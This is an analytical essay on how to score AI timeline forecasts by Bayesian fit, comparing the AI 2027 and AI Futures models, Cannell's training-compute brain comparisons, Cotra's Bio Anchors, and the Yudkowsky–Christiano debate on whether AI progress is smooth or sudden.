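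The doubling time does incur a penalty, through the Occam factor. Its 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months corresponds to a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the data determine the doubling time to within about 10% and the best estimate is in the middle of the range, averaging over the range lowers the score by 2.3 bits compared with the best fit. With a wider range of 1.25 to 18 months, the loss is 3.4 bits.

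The score does not depend on the horizon required for a superhuman coder, although this is one of the parameters that matter most to the forecast. METR's measurements up to 2025 are equally probable whether the requirement is 1.5 months or 10 years, so Lifland's very wide range receives a penalty of zero bits. Yet moving from Jurkovic's median to Lifland's delays the forecast by 28 months under exponential growth.

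The same applies to choices of formula. Suppose a modeller makes five structural choices, each among four equally plausible options, giving 1,024 possible models. If past data can't distinguish them, the set as a whole isn't penalised, but each model gets only 1/1,024 of its probability. A forecast from one model will be too narrow, even if every parameter in it has a wide range. The five-year difference between the AI 2027 model and its successor suggests how much uncertainty such a forecast can leave out.

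Fixing a parameter, as the AI 2027 model did with the 10% change per doubling, also avoids the penalty. A fair prior would include other values the modellers might have chosen, such as 5% or 15%.

### Parameters that the past cannot test

Some parameters have no effect until AI has fully automated coding. One example is how fast progress would be if a company had unlimited coding labour but the same computing power. Another is whether research taste keeps improving at the same rate beyond the best humans. No company has yet had an Automated Coder, so the past is equally probable under every value of such a parameter, and the posterior is the same as the prior.

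These parameters largely decide what happens after the Automated Coder. The model includes a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. This occurs if research taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. It happened in 38% of Lifland's December 2025 simulations, a figure that comes almost entirely from judgement about how present relationships continue. Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about this part of the model within a year, and thought disputes over how to build it mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

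Measurements of today's systems can help a little in setting these parameters. The August update cites unpublished results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised the parameter for how fast research taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3. Such a test gives evidence about the rate up to the human level, but not about the further assumption that the same rate continues beyond it.

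### Known mechanisms and restated intuitions

The modellers' best defence is that leaving out a mechanism is also a judgement. AI already helps with AI research to some extent, and companies can't increase spending on computing power at the present rate forever. A forecaster who uses a plain exponential curve assumes that such effects are zero or cancel out. If we know they exist, a model that includes them should forecast better once they become large, even if a simpler curve fits the past equally well.

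One participant in the debate answered that if the result is very sensitive to parameters chosen because they feel right, forecasters might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland conceded that he had probably adjusted parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent, and that having so many free parameters was a reason for distrust. A later comment on the AI Futures Project blog supports the suspicion that intuition influences the forecasts. It offers a guess about the main reason, apart from the explicit parameters, that the two main forecasters give different dates for the Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's intuition about coding agents suggests 2027 or 2028, and the other forecaster's suggests a later date.

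But the models have also changed what their builders believed. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 largely because of the AI 2027 model, and better modelling of AI research later lengthened the forecasts by several years. Writing the assumptions down also let an outsider find mistakes in them.

It seems right to include a known mechanism, but knowing that it exists is no evidence of how strong it is. The range for its strength should include values near zero, so that the simple curve is a special case of the model. The simulation will then usually give a wider forecast than the curve. If it gives a narrower or much earlier one, the extra confidence must come from the parameters set by judgement, and readers who don't share those judgements have no reason to share that confidence.

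### A hindcast from 2022

We could test part of such a model by restricting it to information available at the end of 2022 and scoring its forecasts for 2023 to 2026. The judged ranges would have to meet the same restriction, so they could come from forecasts published by then or from a language model trained only on earlier text. We would then use the prequential method to score the forecasts of measured horizons, one leading system at a time, allowing for measurement error. We would score an exponential curve with a stated scatter in the same way, along with versions of the simulation that each have one mechanism switched off. The difference in total logarithmic score between the full simulation and each of these versions would show, in bits, how much the missing mechanism improves the forecasts.

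A rough version with only two systems shows what might happen. The 80% horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-3 and 8 seconds for GPT-3.5, which is two doublings in roughly 22 months. For early 2025, a constant doubling time gives 73 seconds, and a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last gives 173 seconds. METR measured 15 minutes. If the forecasts have a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one doubling, the superexponential curve scores 5.4 bits better, but with a standard deviation of two doublings it scores only 1.4 bits better. Both forecasts were far too low, so a model frozen in 2022 would have needed very wide ranges to do well.

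The choice of measure would still involve hindsight, because METR only introduced time horizons in 2025. The test would also provide almost no evidence about AI speeding up AI research. A 10% speed-up of algorithmic progress in 2025 speeds up overall progress by 5%. Over a year with 2.7 doublings, that adds 0.13 doublings, while METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings.

The April 2025 code is public, so anyone can score that version on later data without this problem. The arrival date itself will add information slowly. Lifland's simpler model gave a superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving by October 2025, and it lost 0.15 bits when none had arrived by then. If none has arrived by August 2027, its total loss will be 1 bit. Forecasts made since August 2026 will be even harder to score, because they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments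 or companies slow it down, a late arrival won't count against these forecasts.

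## Models that compare AI training compute with brains

In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed judging timeline models by their simplicity and their fit to the past. He also built a model meant to do well on both. It relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Cannell argued that capability depends mainly on this number in both animal brains and artificial neural networks. He gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032.

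Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, also compares computers with brains. Cannell thought it would fail his test because it couldn't account for the progress AI had already made. Neither he nor the people who argued with him calculated a score for either model, but we can estimate roughly how much some of the evidence should affect the scores.

### Cannell's model

Cannell proposed that the capability of the best systems is proportional to

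P = C × T

where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps during training. For a brain, he usually takes the number of synapses (connections between neurons) as C and assumes 100 steps per second until the animal matures. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, so its P is 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶, or 10¹⁷ operations. For artificial networks, he mostly uses published estimates.

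The table shows most of the systems he compared. Capacity is the number of bits that a system's connections can store.

| System | Training compute (operations) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ |
| Network that reads handwritten digits | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| AlexNet (classifies images) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| CLIP (classifies images) | 10²¹ | 10¹² |
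| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ | 10¹² |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ |
| VPT (plays Minecraft) | 5 × 10²² | 3 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3 (language) | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Chinchilla (language) | 6 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Human linguistic cortex | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

Cannell then plotted the growth of training compute and marked when the largest AI projects would match each brain. By this method, AI should have reached the level of a roundworm in the mid-1990s, a honey bee between 2012 and 2016 and a raven between 2016 and 2024. It should reach the human level between 2026 and 2032. Narrower abilities should come earlier, with human-level vision or language in 2024, give or take three years.

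Cannell reached the 75% by estimating what a more detailed version of the model would give and then allowing for three ways it could fail, so the figure doesn't follow from the formula. The first was that chips might stop improving. He considered this unlikely to matter because graphics chips about to go on sale could supply 10²⁵ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. The second was that the human brain might have a special design, but he argued that it has the same main parts as other primates' brains and that evolution had too little time to invent a new design. The third was that companies might find general AI too risky to be profitable. He found this somewhat convincing, but expected it to delay AGI by years, not decades. He also cited Roodman's growth model as an outside check.

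Cannell's full list also includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022. They performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times his figure for a human brain, without learning anything. He treats compute as a limit on capability, and says that general intelligence also needs a suitable design, training environment and objective. This makes the model harder to refute, because a weak system with a lot of compute doesn't contradict it. For example, GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, three times the human figure. If capability were proportional to P, GPT-4 should have outperformed people in all areas. Cannell's model doesn't predict this, because it gives each project of that size only a small chance of producing AGI.

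### What the rankings are worth

Cannell claimed that if a committee of experts ranked brains and networks by intelligence, P would explain the ranking much better than any other simple measure he knew of. The ranking is hypothetical, but hardly anyone would dispute the order of the six whole brains in the table.

Six animals can stand in 6! = 720 orders. Random guessing gives the correct order a probability of 1/720, and no rule can give it more than 1, so getting the order right is worth at most log₂ 720, or 9.5 bits. The three vision networks (the digit reader, AlexNet and CLIP) have six possible orders, so they add at most 2.6 bits. The total is at most 12.1 bits, or odds of 4,320 to 1 against random guessing.

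A rule earns all 12.1 bits only if it assigns its ranking a probability of 1, and it would then lose infinitely many bits if a single animal were out of place. Cannell didn't state how probable errors were. If each pair of animals in the wrong order makes a ranking half as probable, the rule gives the correct order of the six brains a probability of 0.053 and scores 5.3 bits more than guessing. If each wrong pair makes a ranking ten times less probable, the rule scores 8.7 bits more than guessing.

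Cannell considers his figures for brains accurate only to about a factor of ten, so some allowance for error is necessary. The raven's P is ten times the cat's, but if each estimate has a standard error of a factor of ten, there is a 24% chance that the cat's is actually larger.

A bigger problem is that ranking the six brains and the three vision networks by capacity gives the same order as ranking them by compute. Ranking them by time does too, if we use age at maturity for the animals (from about 10⁵ seconds for the roundworm to 10⁹ for a person) and release date for the networks. We therefore can't tell from these rankings whether compute or capacity matters more.

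Preferring simplicity doesn't clearly help either. Under the score for formulas that Desmond used in astronomy, training compute written as C × T takes 4.8 bits because it has three symbols of three kinds, while capacity takes zero bits because it is a single symbol. But someone who treats training compute as one basic quantity can write it with a single symbol too.

Compute and capacity rank some pairs differently. Chinchilla has more training compute than GPT-3 but slightly less capacity, and it does better on most language tests, which favors the compute rule by at most one bit. The larger differences are between networks and animals. Capacity ranks a cat above VPT, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, while compute ranks it below all three. People don't agree about whether a language model is more intelligent than a cat, so there is no known outcome to test either rule against.

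Cannell replied to a similar doubt that he could add hundreds or thousands of brains and networks with the same general result, and that with so much data even a weak correlation would give such a simple model an enormous posterior probability. He is right if the alternative is guessing. If the system with more compute were the more capable one in 600 of 1,000 independent pairs, a rule that gave it a 60% chance each time would score 29 bits better than guessing. But pairs that share a system aren't independent, and a rule based on capacity might gain nearly as much. To compare the two rules, we'd need many pairs for which they give different answers and experts agree on which system is more capable.

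### Which systems were in the comparison

Cannell says he chose the systems semi-randomly, by importance, well before calculating anything. This is a sensible precaution, but he leaves out of the table an animal he discusses, the long-finned pilot whale, which would have lowered the score. It has about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ cortical neurons, compared with a human's 1.5 × 10¹⁰, and matures about 50% faster. If the two species have the same number of synapses per neuron, the whale's P is about 1.6 times the human figure.

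Cannell attributes this to the open ocean, which offers whales little to learn from and few uses for tools. He adds that language lets people learn from the recorded experience of their ancestors, so an educated person can draw on far more data than one lifetime supplies. Both points are plausible, but P = CT includes neither. A model that includes them fits the whale better but takes more bits to describe.

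The comparison with VPT caused the sharpest dispute. OpenAI trained VPT first on recordings of people playing Minecraft and then by trial and error, and it learned to craft diamond tools. Cannell added the comparison in October 2022, after publishing the model, and at first wrote that VPT played as well as trained humans. Rohin Shah, who helped organise a competition for Minecraft agents, objected that this was wildly false. Cannell soon agreed and narrowed the claim to diamond crafting.

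He agreed partly because VPT had far less training compute than a human, which made the claim inconsistent with his own model. The correction was right, but this reason is circular, because if we use P to help judge how capable systems are, the resulting ranking can't test P.

Shah also thought that VPT was well below the level of a cat, because a simulated world is usually much less varied than the real one and VPT might have memorised common human strategies without being able to plan. Cannell replied that a cat's brain connected to Minecraft probably couldn't learn to make diamond tools, while VPT's training method could probably learn to hunt and ambush in a cat simulator. He added that much of a cat's skill comes from innate movement patterns that the learning part of its brain only has to direct. Shah accepted that leaving out this innate help would make the comparison more reasonable,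 but didn't expect VPT's method to match a cat in a simulator as varied as the real world.

Cannell and Shah hardly disagreed about an event they could observe. Cannell gave about a 20% chance that anyone would win the top award in Shah's competition that year, and Shah found this reasonable. The result could therefore give them little evidence about whether VPT was as intelligent as a cat.

Another reader thought that Gato, a network that DeepMind trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell put it closer to a raven. In his table, a raven has 2,000 times as much training compute as a lizard. When observers disagree this much about a system's capability, they can use that system to support almost any relationship between capability and compute.

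### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimates when developers will be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution's. When she released it, Cotra warned that many of the inputs were still changing. *Biological Anchors*, a review by Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's headline probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

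*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which introduces Davidson's successor model, describes Bio Anchors as having three factors: the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, the algorithmic progress that lowers this requirement over time, and the compute that developers can buy, which depends on prices and spending. The forecast date is when developers can buy enough compute to meet the falling requirement.

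The first factor is the most subjective. Cotra made several estimates from biology and gave each a weight. One counts the operations a human brain performs while growing up, and another counts those of all animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Most of the weight is on estimates for training a neural network about as large as the brain. These have the form

training compute = F × H × D

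where F is the number of operations needed to run the network for a second, D is the number of examples it must learn from, and H is the "horizon length". H is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a small change has improved the network. Predicting the next word in a text has a very short horizon because the answer comes at once. Learning to run a company might have a horizon of months. In round numbers, the short, medium and long horizons lead to requirements of 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations.

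Cannell objected that horizon length was a new term that machine-learning papers didn't use, and that it mainly served to increase the requirement. If it were real, he argued, researchers would have found it when they measured how performance improves with compute. The closest real effects he could think of were rare rewards in trial-and-error learning and systems that learn how to learn, and neither seemed unavoidable to him. Kokotajlo also doubted the concept, but he gave no weight to the term's absence from papers and asked for an argument about the concept itself.

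METR's time horizons don't settle this dispute, despite the similar name, because Cotra's H multiplies the compute needed to train a system, and a system trained mainly on short predictions might still complete long tasks. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander uses METR's results to rule out the shortest horizon, which seems to confuse the two quantities. He also reports that the choice of horizon matters less than it appears, because using only horizons of hours to days gives almost the same date as Cotra's full weighted average.

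### Does Bio Anchors fail on the past?

Cannell objected that Bio Anchors is not a Bayesian model because it has no likelihood, meaning that it isn't designed to derive the known history of AI. Kokotajlo replied that people normally use "Bayesian" more loosely and that Bio Anchors certainly qualifies. He also thought that Bio Anchors and Cannell's own model retrodicted deep learning about equally well. In another exchange he conceded that Cannell's model retrodicted it better, but said that Cannell had made little effort to show this.

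Cannell claimed that applying Bio Anchors to vision would imply that AI was still nowhere near primate level. Kokotajlo asked to see the math, which he said could be strong evidence for shorter timelines. Cannell later admitted that he would have to study Bio Anchors more closely first, since he hadn't looked at it when he wrote up his own model.

For a rough calculation, suppose that F and D are both proportional to the size of a network, so that a network a thousandth the size of the human brain needs a millionth of the compute. An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human's, and its visual cortex has about a tenth of that. Bio Anchors gives 10³⁰ operations for a whole human brain with a short horizon, which scales down to 10²⁴ for the monkey's visual cortex. Cannell ranks CLIP slightly above this cortex, and training CLIP took 10²¹ operations.

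| Network | Matching part of a brain | Compute used | Cannell's model | Bio Anchors, short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| CLIP | A tenth of that cortex | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | 10²² |
| Chinchilla | Human linguistic cortex | 6 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| Chinchilla | A hundredth of that cortex | 6 × 10²³ | 10²² | 10²⁴ |

The second row reflects Cannell's own estimate that classifying images involves only about 10% of the neurons for vision. If we assume bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, Cannell's model beats Bio Anchors by 6.5 bits in the first row. In the second row, both models miss by a factor of ten, so their scores are equal.

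Language gives a similar result. If Chinchilla matches the whole linguistic cortex, Cannell's model scores 12.8 bits better than Bio Anchors. As evidence for this match, Cannell cites brain-imaging studies in which the internal activity of language models closely predicts activity in the brain's language areas. But a network can form similar representations without being equally capable. If Chinchilla matches only a hundredth of the linguistic cortex, Bio Anchors scores 2.2 bits better.

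So whether Cannell's charge is right depends on how generously one judges the networks. Kokotajlo raised this problem when he asked what would follow if he didn't accept that AI was already as impressive as a bee or a raven. He found vision the most promising test because it was hard to deny that computers had become good at it.

The two models also overlap more than the argument suggests. For a human, Cannell's P is essentially Cotra's estimate from the operations a brain performs while growing up, so his model resembles that part of hers, extended to other animals. One could therefore use the scores to update her weights. If the growing-up estimate starts with a weight of 5%, a lead of 6.5 bits would raise that weight to 83%, while equal scores would leave it unchanged.

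### Framework or forecast?

Defenders of Bio Anchors often separate its framework from the inputs Cotra chose. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) treats it as a tool for informing timelines, not a complete forecast. In a comment on Cotra's draft, Kokotajlo called it the best work on AI timelines anyone had written. He said the framework assumes almost nothing, because even someone who thinks data matter more than compute can express that view through the inputs. With his preferred inputs, it predicted transformative AI in the 2020s.

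The same equations can give 2025 or 2052, depending on the inputs. This flexibility is useful to forecasters, but it means the framework has no likelihood of its own. To score it, we'd need to put a prior on the inputs and compute a marginal likelihood.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach, whatever the inputs. He argues through imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010. One did in 2008, but AGI didn't follow.

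Yudkowsky's explanation is that predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing three things: the available computing power, the state of knowledge about algorithms, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about the third.

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's amount of computation is enough for intelligence but may not be necessary, so it does not establish how much AI would need. Computers can perform billions of steps one after another in the time a neuron takes for about a hundred, and some problems take far less computation to solve that way. The brain also uses about half a million times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum for its computation, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that evolution hasn't perfected it. He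 concludes that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build it with fewer operations.

How badly Moravec's forecast failed depends on which of his statements one scores. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists his 1988 forecast for AGI as 2010 and his 1999 revision as 2040. But several readers of the 1988 book point out that the date before 2010 was for a humanlike computer costing $10 million. Moravec expected the same power in a $1,000 machine by 2030, and robots that surpass people in every important way within about 50 years, so on this reading his forecast hasn't failed yet.

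Yudkowsky's third factor is missing from any forecast based only on the human brain, since nobody has yet built an AGI that would show how much compute one requires. Cannell's approach offers a partial answer, because comparing vision networks with visual cortex gives evidence about the requirement for vision. If several such comparisons came out within a factor of ten, we could reasonably expect something similar for the whole brain. But they wouldn't rule out a better algorithm, and the comparisons above are too uncertain to show that the rule holds even for parts of the brain.

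### A wrong number in a reasonable structure

Alexander wrote the most detailed review so far of Bio Anchors. He thinks its structure has held up well, because AI has improved mainly through more compute and steady gains in efficiency, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected. But progress has been much faster than Cotra assumed. Using figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI, Alexander estimates that effective compute (compute times algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson expected. At a constant rate, growing by a factor of 10¹² would take 11.7 years at Alexander's estimate and 21.6 years at theirs.

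Most of the error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's forecast assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it triples each year. She had warned that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative system nobody has built.

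Even without her adjustment, the estimate would have been far too low. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between 30% a year and threefold growth, and the choice of task accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten cites later research that found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

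Alexander reports that Davidson's model, with the corrected figures, gives AGI in 2030. Crox's calculation shows that this date depends on both the corrected growth rates and a lower compute requirement for AGI. He lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations (at 2022 efficiency) because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
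|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's average over a range of scenarios was 2030. Researchers can measure growth in compute, although algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure precisely. The lower requirement depends on a judgement about what 2024 systems could do, and on Davidson's assumption about how much more compute it takes to get from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. Better data therefore explain only part of the move to 2030.

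Alexander also counts it in the model's favour that 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because current forecasts aren't outcomes and the people who make them have seen the same growth in compute. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, Cotra's original date will have been much more accurate than the corrected one.

A wrong parameter and a wrong structure can produce the same bad forecast, but they need different fixes. If a parameter is wrong, some other plausible value will fit the data, and a model that had included that value in its prior would have lost only a few bits. Suppose two versions of Bio Anchors had centred their priors for annual growth on 3.6, one with a standard error of a factor of 2 and the other with a factor of 1.26. When growth turned out to be 10.7, the narrower version would have scored 12.8 bits worse, although both use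 the same equations. Alexander notes that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a similar criticism in 2022, arguing that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it used single values rather than distributions for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices.

Davidson's framework, as Open Philanthropy describes it, assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up methods within the current paradigm. If AGI needs an entirely different method, the framework's structure is wrong, and changing the numbers won't fix it. Nobody could have found this flaw in advance from the record of compute growth.

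Another structural assumption is that algorithmic progress multiplies compute without depending on it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances that found the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, part of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute.

These two structures are hard to tell apart using past data, because compute and efficiency have risen together. Their forecasts diverge once compute growth slows. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3.6. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows by a factor of only 2.1 a year, and the same total increase in effective compute takes twice as long.

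## Verbal models without a stated likelihood

Much of the argument about AI timelines is about verbal claims, such as "intelligence comes from scale" or "progress will be smooth", rather than equations like those disputed in Bio Anchors. The length of such a claim is a poor guide to the view's prior, and the claim has no stated likelihood.

### Short sentences and long programs

The explanation "a witch did it" is a stock example in discussions of Solomonoff's theory. Choosing its four words from a vocabulary of 16,000 takes at most 56 bits. The sentence can be this short because it relies on the listener to know what a witch is. A program that made predictions from it would be far longer, because it would have to specify a witch, including a mind with wishes and the power to carry them out at a distance.

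The word "it" in "the witch did it" leaves out more information. Suppose the witch made 20 coin tosses come out in a particular order. Unless the speaker can say which order she wanted, writing down the results still takes 20 bits, the same as for a fair coin, plus the bits needed to describe the witch.

"Intelligence comes from scale" is just as short, but Cannell's full version applies to networks and learning algorithms that are sufficiently flexible and efficient, with a sensible balance between network size and the amount of data. Deriving GPT-3 from this would require a definition of "sufficiently flexible", which would contain a good deal of machine-learning research. Readers who know that research hardly notice the missing definition, because they judge the theory's length given what they already know. This is fair only if rival theories can draw on the same knowledge. A researcher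 in 1990 who was used to thinking in terms of search and planning might have judged Cannell's theory to be longer than a rival.

Vagueness can also make a view simpler than its critics assume. "The brain has some special architecture" doesn't specify which one. If there are 1,024 possible architectures and each has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the claim that one of them is right has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰. A critic who treats the view as if it specified a single architecture penalizes it by 10 bits too many. The vagueness should lower the view's likelihood instead, because different architectures lead to different predictions.

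One participant in the online debate compared people's judgments of complexity to measurements with an extremely noisy ruler. On this account, scientists give more credit to predictions than to retrodictions because they are bad at judging how many bits a theory contains and so miss special pleading. If two people's estimates of a view's complexity differ by 10 bits, a 4-bit advantage in fit won't settle their disagreement.

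### Views that fit every outcome

Under any view, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. Suppose AI progress in a given year can be slower than before, about the same or faster. Someone who never stated a forecast might say afterwards, whichever happened, that their view had made it 80% likely. They would be claiming 240% in total. A forecaster with no idea what to expect would have given each outcome 33% in advance, so the other person's view gets an undeserved advantage of 1.26 bits a year. After ten years, that advantage amounts to odds of about 6,300 to 1 in the view's favor.

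The choice of events can change the result just as much. Suppose that, of 20 past events, 10 favour one view by 1 bit each and the other 10 favour its rival by 1 bit each. Together they favour neither view, but if each side counts only the events it finds striking, each can report odds of 1,024 to 1 in its own favour.

Even honest people tend to overestimate, once they know an outcome, how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Someone who would have given an event 20% may sincerely recall 40%, which adds 1 bit to their view's score. The bias can also shrink a real difference between two views' scores. If a rival view would have given the same event 40% and its holders now recall 60%, its true lead of 1 bit shrinks to 0.58 bits when the recalled 60% is compared with the recalled 40%.

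In an imaginary dialogue in Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), a literal-minded character asks why anyone should test a hypothesis by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian could just as well update after seeing the evidence. Her Bayesian friend replies that people are biased, and that making predictions protects them from rationalising afterwards.

### Scale against special architecture

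Cannell's 2022 post compares two explanations of why only humans have complex technology. On the scale view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that became larger and trained for longer, until people could pass on knowledge reliably enough for culture to build up. On the architecture view, evolution found some new mechanism in our ancestors, perhaps "a unique core of generality". Cannell goes through the history of AI and asks which view's supporters would be more surprised by it.

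In 1990, Cannell writes, the brain's special ability might plausibly have been planning, which chess seemed to measure. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by scaling up known search methods. (Cannell dates this to 1996, but Kasparov won that year's match.) By 2010 the special ability might have been pattern recognition, since machine vision was still very poor, but AlexNet transformed the field in 2012. Programs that learned to play Atari games and Go followed. Language was the remaining candidate, but Cannell thought the rapid improvement of GPT-2 and GPT-3 through scale should cast serious doubt on that idea too.

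The story is persuasive, but it contains no likelihoods. Below are illustrative likelihoods for four of the milestones. Each is the probability that a program reached the given level by the given date, mainly by applying more computing power to known methods.

| Milestone | Scale view | Architecture view | Lead of scale (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
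| AlphaGo, 2015 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Deep Blue has little effect on the comparison because hardly anyone regarded its search method as a model of human thought, so people who believed in a special architecture could easily have expected a computer to win at chess this way. The four milestones together have a probability of 0.06 on the scale view and 0.0031 on the architecture view, which favors the scale view by 4.3 bits, or 19 to 1.

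Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the milestones were independent given each view. But AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 all relied on large neural networks, so AlexNet's success was a reason to expect the others. To allow for this, we can split the architecture view into two equally likely versions. In the broad version, the special mechanism matters for vision, games and language, and the three milestones have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02. In the narrow version, it matters only for general reasoning, and the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.18. The averages match the table, but success on all three is now more likely under the architecture view, because the same version can account for all of them, and scale's lead falls to 3.0 bits.

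Correlated milestones don't always count for less. The scale view could also have two versions, one in which enough computing power arrives early and one in which it arrives late. If the three milestones have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 under the early version, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 under the late version, the averages again match the table and the lead returns to 4.2 bits. The lead would be smallest if AlexNet had led both sides to assign the same probabilities to AlphaGo and GPT-3. Only Deep Blue and AlexNet would then contribute to the lead, for a total of 1.3 bits.

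Cannell's history of milestones also leaves out disappointments. By his figures, GPT-3 trained on about 80 times as many words as a person takes in by the age of 30. GPT-4 used more training compute than he estimates for a human brain, but it did not match people in general. Robots lagged behind other kinds of AI, as he acknowledges. Suppose these three facts have probabilities of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.4 under the scale view, and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 under the architecture view. Including them reduces the scale view's original lead by 2.6 bits, to 1.7 bits.

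Cannell can answer that robots need affordable bodies and efficient chips, and that the brain's language areas learn from much more than words. These reasonable answers make the disappointments less surprising on the scale view, but they lengthen its description.

The total changes again if a defender reduces the architecture view to its narrow version. The milestones favour scale over the narrow version by only 2.1 bits, but they favour the narrow version over the broad one by 7.2 bits. They are therefore much better evidence about what a special architecture could be for than about whether the brain has one. If the narrow version started with half of the architecture view's prior, we should add 1 bit to scale's lead. Defenders might reply that the narrow version was always the sensible reading and deserves the whole prior. Neither side can prove its figure, because no one wrote down in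 advance how to split the prior between the two versions.

| Treatment of the evidence | Lead of scale (bits) | Odds for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent milestones | 4.3 | 19 to 1 |
| Architecture view in two versions | 3.0 | 8 to 1 |
| Both views in two versions | 4.2 | 19 to 1 |
| Same expectations after AlexNet | 1.3 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Independent, with disappointments | 1.7 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Narrow version alone | 2.1 | 4.2 to 1 |
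| Narrow version alone, with disappointments | −0.5 | 1 to 1.4 |

Both sides could accept every fact behind this table and still disagree about which view does better. Even if one view did much better, that wouldn't by itself show when AGI will arrive. Cannell thinks AGI may need new algorithms as well as scale, and someone who believes a special mechanism is missing may expect researchers to find it soon.

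### Yudkowsky and Christiano on history

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated in writing whether AI progress comes smoothly or in jumps. Christiano had argued in an earlier essay that very powerful AI would transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay close to normal until AI abruptly ended the world.

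Yudkowsky's historical examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours but whose effects on the world are not. Another example was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier, the same pile of uranium and graphite had been just short of sustaining one, so the reactor had a precursor, but a useless one. Yudkowsky complained that one can find something continuous before any jump, so a believer in smooth progress can always claim to have been right.

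Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do optimise AI for usefulness. He also thought rapid progress was easier on problems that had attracted little money, and Go had attracted very little before DeepMind took it up. Yudkowsky objected that theories that explain away the few contrary data points often deserve low priors.

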